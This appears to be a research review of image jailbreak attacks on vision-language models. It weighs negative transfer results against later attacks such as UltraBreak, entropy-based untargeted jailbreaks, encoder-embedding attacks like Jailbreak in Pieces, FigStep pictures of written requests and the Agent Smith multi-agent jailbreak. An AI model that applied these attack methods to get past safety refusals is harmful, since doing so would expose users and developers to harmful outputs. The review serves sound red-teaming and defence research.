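Schaeffer and colleagues' main negative results come from 30 open VLMs and three ensembles drawn from those 30, although their abstract describes a "diverse set of over 40". The models combine many different encoders and language models, but 28 of the 30 belong to the Prismatic family. Schaeffer and colleagues built some of these themselves, using the family's own training code.

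| | What the researchers tested | What they did not test |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A vision encoder joined to a language model by a connector | Early-fusion models |
| Size | Language models with 2 to 13 billion parameters | Larger models |
| Safety training | Some language models had it before assembly | VLMs trained to refuse after assembly |
| Optimisation | One loss and one standard optimiser | Methods designed to improve transfer |
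| Images | One image for many requests, with no limit on pixel changes | Images for a single request, or restricted images |
| Text | The harmful request alone | A request with an added template or suffix |
| Targets | Open models | Commercial models |

Some of these conditions made the attacker's task easier, since the targets had weak defences and many shared an encoder or a language model with the surrogate. The later work on restricted images suggests that freedom to change every pixel made transfer harder, although it had seemed like an advantage.

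Requiring images to be universal made the attack harder. Someone who wants an answer to one question does not need an image that also works on hundreds of others. Rando and colleagues tested images made for one request at a time, and these also failed to transfer, but the only surrogate was an early-fusion model.

Within these limits, the study rules out several expectations that were reasonable in early 2024. Sharing an encoder or a language model is not enough for an ordinary optimised image to transfer between two VLMs. Attacking eight varied models together does not reliably make images transfer, and neither does optimising for much longer.

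The negative results apply only to the search procedure used. Transferable images may still exist, and a different procedure may find them, as UltraBreak later did for some open models of similar size.

### How far zero transfers limit the true rate

Schaeffer and colleagues did not calculate confidence limits, but a rough calculation shows how much a run of failures can establish. Suppose that every attack has the same probability p of producing an image that transfers to at least one other model, and that the outcomes are independent. The probability of no transfer in n attacks is then

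(1 − p)^n

The largest p that would still give n failures in a row 5 percent of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Under these assumptions, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the transfer rate is 9.5 percent for the 30 attacked models and 63 percent for the three ensembles. The ensemble results are therefore compatible with a method that transfers more than half the time.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as a trial.

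| One trial is | Failures | Upper limit on the transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| A pair made up of an attacked model and a target | 870 | 0.3% |
| An attacked model | 30 | 9.5% |
| A language model | 11 | 24% |
| An ensemble | 3 | 63% |

The 870 pairs assume that the researchers scored each image on all 29 other models. The limit in that row looks stronger than it is because the pairs are far from independent. Each image appears in 29 pairs, so if the optimiser produced an image that suits only its surrogate, all 29 fail for the same reason.

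The 30 attacked models are not independent either. They contain only 11 language models, counting each size and version separately, and even fewer kinds of encoder. If attacks tend to have the same outcome on VLMs with the same language model, the 30 trials carry less information than 30 independent ones. Treating each language model as one trial raises the limit to 24 percent, but this probably overcorrects, because VLMs with the same language model differed in other ways.

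Each ensemble left out 22 of the 30 models, so any two ensembles shared at least 14 targets. If those targets happened to be unusually resistant, that would have affected the results for both ensembles.

A more basic problem is that every attack used the same loss and the same optimiser. If that method tends to overfit, its failures have a common cause, and running it on another 30 models would mostly confirm that it overfits. The calculation can put an upper limit on how often this attack succeeds on similar models, but not on how often a different attack would succeed, or how often this one would succeed on closed models, which the researchers did not test.

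Even a low transfer rate could be enough for an attacker, who can make many images and needs only one that works. If each new ensemble had a 10 percent chance of producing a transferable image, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts would be about 88 percent. To rule out a 10 percent rate with 95 percent confidence, researchers would need to see 29 independent ensembles all fail.

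These limits are wide because the experiments are expensive, and they are not evidence that the true rate is close to them. A method that worked half the time on some models would probably have visibly raised a few scores, but the ensembles showed no sign of partial success.

### From open models to closed ones

The conclusion that closed systems are safe from image jailbreaks optimised on other models depends on four assumptions: that the tested models are representative of closed ones, that the attack tested is about as strong as attacks get, that attackers lack models closely resembling their target, and that no other kind of image attack works.

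It is reasonable to treat the tested models as representative, because images that fail to transfer even to small VLMs with weak defences should do no better on large VLMs that a company has carefully trained to refuse. Tests on commercial models mostly support this. Chen and colleagues recorded no successes with ordinary optimised images on GPT-4V, and the careful tests of newer attacks found gains close to zero on the largest models.

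The argument assumes that closed models have at least as much of whatever made the images fail. Refusals do not seem to be the reason, since the images failed on models that rarely refused. The reason may instead be that separately trained connectors respond differently to strange images. In that case, a closed model might be easier to attack if its developer trained it on far more pictures and this made its responses to unusual images more like those of other well-trained models. It might be harder to attack if the extra training made those responses more stable.

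Schaeffer and colleagues place Claude 3, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro in the same class as the models they attacked, which they define as models that take text and images and produce text. This is accurate, but the closed models may have a different internal design. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not release the weights, so outsiders cannot check whether these models use a connector like Prismatic's.

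The assumption about the attack's strength is the weakest of the four. Schaeffer and colleagues rejected it themselves, writing that they lacked the computing power to explore more sophisticated attacks. Cui and colleagues have since shown that a restricted image and a different loss can make jailbreaks transfer between open models that are not closely related.

*Break the Brake, Not the Wheel* questions the loss in another way. *Break the Brake, Not the Wheel* (2026) is a paper about untargeted jailbreaks, in which the attacker does not ask for any particular response. The 2024 loss rewards an image for making a model give one set answer to each request. The later paper drops this requirement and works with the model's uncertainty about its next token, which is usually measured as entropy:

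H = − Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible token. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model is choosing only between a token that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. If their probabilities are 0.97 and 0.03, the entropy is about 0.13. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is about 0.67, and a small push could change the outcome.

In the paper's preliminary experiment, refusals depended mostly on high-entropy tokens. At those positions, tokens that do not lead to a refusal already had substantial probability before any attack. An image might therefore only have to make those tokens somewhat more likely, which is a much smaller change than forcing a fixed opening phrase.

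An untargeted attack might transfer better, since Liu and colleagues' altered images of 2016 transferred far more often when any wrong label would do than when they had to cause a chosen one. But a model that stops refusing does not necessarily become useful to someone who wants to do harm. Making the model more uncertain can also produce vague or incoherent text, so the strict scoring of the 2024 study matters even more for an untargeted attack.

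### Attackers who have a close surrogate

The third assumption is usually right for a company's private model, because outsiders rarely have a model as similar to it as the nine near-identical Prismatic models are to one another. It is wrong for fine-tuned copies of open models, because an attacker can download the original and optimise an image on it.

It is also wrong when a deployed system runs an open model unchanged, because the attacker then has the target itself and does not need transfer. This matters for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools and sometimes exchange messages with each other. In their survey, Jain and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment, *Agent Smith*, in which one optimised image jailbroke a large population of agents. If all the agents in a population run the same open model, an image that works on one can work on all of them.

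Jain and colleagues use the term gray-box access for the case in between, where the attacker knows some of a system's parts. They point out that developers often combine open components, such as a vision encoder, with private ones. The 2024 study suggests that knowing the encoder helps an attacker little, since jailbreak images did not transfer between VLMs that shared one.

However, that result is specific to a loss calculated from the language model's answers. An attacker can instead optimise an image, without using a language model, so that the encoder turns it into nearly the same vectors as a chosen harmful picture. The survey describes a 2023 attack of this kind, *Jailbreak in Pieces*, whose images, paired with harmless-looking text, steered models towards harmful answers. Any VLM with the same frozen encoder would receive nearly the same vectors, so a shared encoder should help this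 kind of attack much more than one that relies on the language model's answers. The attacker still has to know which encoder the target uses.

### Pictures of written instructions

The fourth assumption fails most clearly. FigStep, which writes the harmful request into the picture, needs no gradients and relies on the ability to read, which nearly all VLMs have. Schaeffer and colleagues include FigStep in their comparison of earlier work, but their experiments test only images optimised with gradients, so their negative result does not cast doubt on this kind of attack.

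Each FigStep picture contains a particular request, so it is not a universal image in the sense of the 2024 study. That hardly matters to an attacker, because making another picture takes no optimisation. In Chen and colleagues' tests, FigStep worked on the open models but had almost no effect on GPT-4V, so companies can train models to refuse such pictures.

FigStep is one of many attacks of this sort. Jain and colleagues list the conditions under which researchers tested 65 attacks on multimodal models.

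| What the attacker could access | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | 36 |
| Full access to the model | 16 |
| Several levels of access | 9 |
| Some of the system's parts | 4 |

Some of the 36 are not jailbreaks, and some transfer images optimised on a surrogate model. But the three jailbreaks the survey uses to represent attackers with no access to a model's internals do not seem to depend on optimised pixel noise. One is FigStep, and the other two disguise the harmful request by transforming it or by splitting it between the picture and the text.

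People can also find working jailbreaks by hand for several VLMs, combining images and text without optimising any pixels on a surrogate. From March to April 2025, the company Gray Swan ran a public contest in which people tried to jailbreak six VLMs with the help of images. According to Ayla Croft, who wrote the company's account, 14,448 of the 41,233 submissions succeeded. This success rate of about 35 percent is not comparable with those in the research papers, because the contestants chose what to submit and could hold long conversations with the models. The figures also do not show how often the same requests would have worked without an image.

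Written requests in pictures do not defeat every model either. Cisco's *Reading Between the Pixels* reports tests of pictures containing hard-to-read written requests, before and after optimised changes to make the text more legible. With text 6 pixels high, all 50 attempts on GPT-4o failed at first, including 35 where the model could not read the text and 10 where it refused. After the changes, only 10 attempts failed because the text was unreadable, but GPT-4o refused most of the requests it could read, with 28 refusals and a net gain of one success.

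The optimisation helped more against Claude. The largest improvement, 28 percent, came on heavily blurred pictures, where Claude had returned an empty response for 39 of 50 before the optimisation. These are small tests by one company, but they separate two steps that a single success rate combines. The model must be able to read the written request, and it must then fail to recognise that it should refuse. Optimising the image can make the request easier to read without weakening the refusal at all.

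A company that relied on the 2024 result would therefore be defending against the wrong attack. Even if no optimised image transferred to its model, users could still send it pictures of text, misleading scenes or requests split between the picture and the message.

### From workshop talk to conference paper

The study appeared under two titles, which can make it look like two pieces of evidence. In December 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues presented it at two workshops of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. At a workshop on building multimodal models responsibly, they gave a talk called *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?*. At a workshop on safe and trustworthy AI agents, they showed a poster called *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*.

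Schaeffer and colleagues kept the second title for the version they published in 2025 at ICLR, another major machine learning conference. The abstracts of all three versions describe the same experiments and reach the same conclusion in nearly the same words. All three mention the two settings with partial transfer and use the same cautious wording about robustness.

The titles give different impressions, though. The workshop talk's title is a question about conditions, and the answer is that images transfer when the surrogates closely resemble the target. The conference title mentions only the failure, so a reader who knows only that title could easily miss that near-identical models produced strong transfer. Both titles are still in use, and Zhang and colleagues cited the workshop version in 2026. The two titles should be counted once in any tally of studies that found no transfer.

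### How later papers cite the result

Gupta and colleagues ask why image jailbreaks fail to transfer between VLMs when attacks on image classifiers and language models do transfer. They treat the negative result as established for the attacks that researchers had tried. This reading fits the evidence as long as the explanation is not extended to all possible images.

Other papers treat the negative result as an obstacle to overcome. Cui and colleagues present UltraBreak as a method that transfers where earlier approaches failed, and they try to explain those failures. Schaeffer and colleagues had listed more transferable attacks as a direction for future research in their 2024 paper. Such progress does not refute their study, because they predicted that transfer might require better constraints or optimisation.

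The abstract of *Break the Brake, Not the Wheel* accurately reports that "gradient-based universal image jailbreaks" showed little or no transfer between models in recent studies. It does not name these studies, but its wording closely follows that of the 2024 paper. It goes further than the evidence when it adds that the results cast doubt on whether transferable multimodal jailbreaks are feasible.

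"Multimodal jailbreaks" is a much larger category that includes pictures of written requests and attacks that combine an image with changed text. Schaeffer and colleagues tested neither, and they wrote that they were not claiming transfer attacks do not exist. The doubt may fairly describe how the field felt about optimised images, but the experiments do not justify it for every attack that uses a picture. Applying it that broadly also makes the new attack look like a bigger reversal than it would be.

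Schaeffer and colleagues are partly responsible for broad readings of their results. In their discussion section, they describe the "apparent robustness" of VLMs compared with language models and classifiers, and suggest that there may be a fundamental difference in how multimodal models process their inputs. Quoting these passages without the caveats can make the finding sound like a property of all VLMs.

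They also overstate the text result they use for comparison. In the same section, they write that the suffixes of Zou and colleagues jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, although the suffixes had little effect on Claude 2 and Zou and colleagues did not measure a success rate for Bard. The paper does point readers to Meade and colleagues for a contrary view. Text jailbreaks do transfer better than image jailbreaks, but the difference is smaller than this passage implies.

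Wang, Hu and colleagues concluded that text suffixes and images each had limited transferability on their own. Simply adding the two together also gave disappointing results, so they designed a joint attack. Their findings agree with the 2024 study on images but offer less support for the idea that text attacks transfer well by comparison.

The 2026 survey by Jain and colleagues describes attacks that transferred between models, including images that were optimised on open vision encoders and made Google's Bard describe pictures wrongly, and a patch that worked on several VLMs. The survey classes these as integrity attacks, which make a model's output incorrect without necessarily breaking its safety rules. Their success is consistent with the negative results on jailbreaks, because making a model misdescribe a picture is a different and probably easier task.

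The survey also calls universal jailbreak images "master keys", but they are universal only in the range of requests they work for, not in the range of models. The survey's example, an attack that optimises an image and text together, belongs to the group in which the attacker has full access to the model. The images in the 2024 study were universal in the same sense, and almost all of them worked only on the models they were made for.
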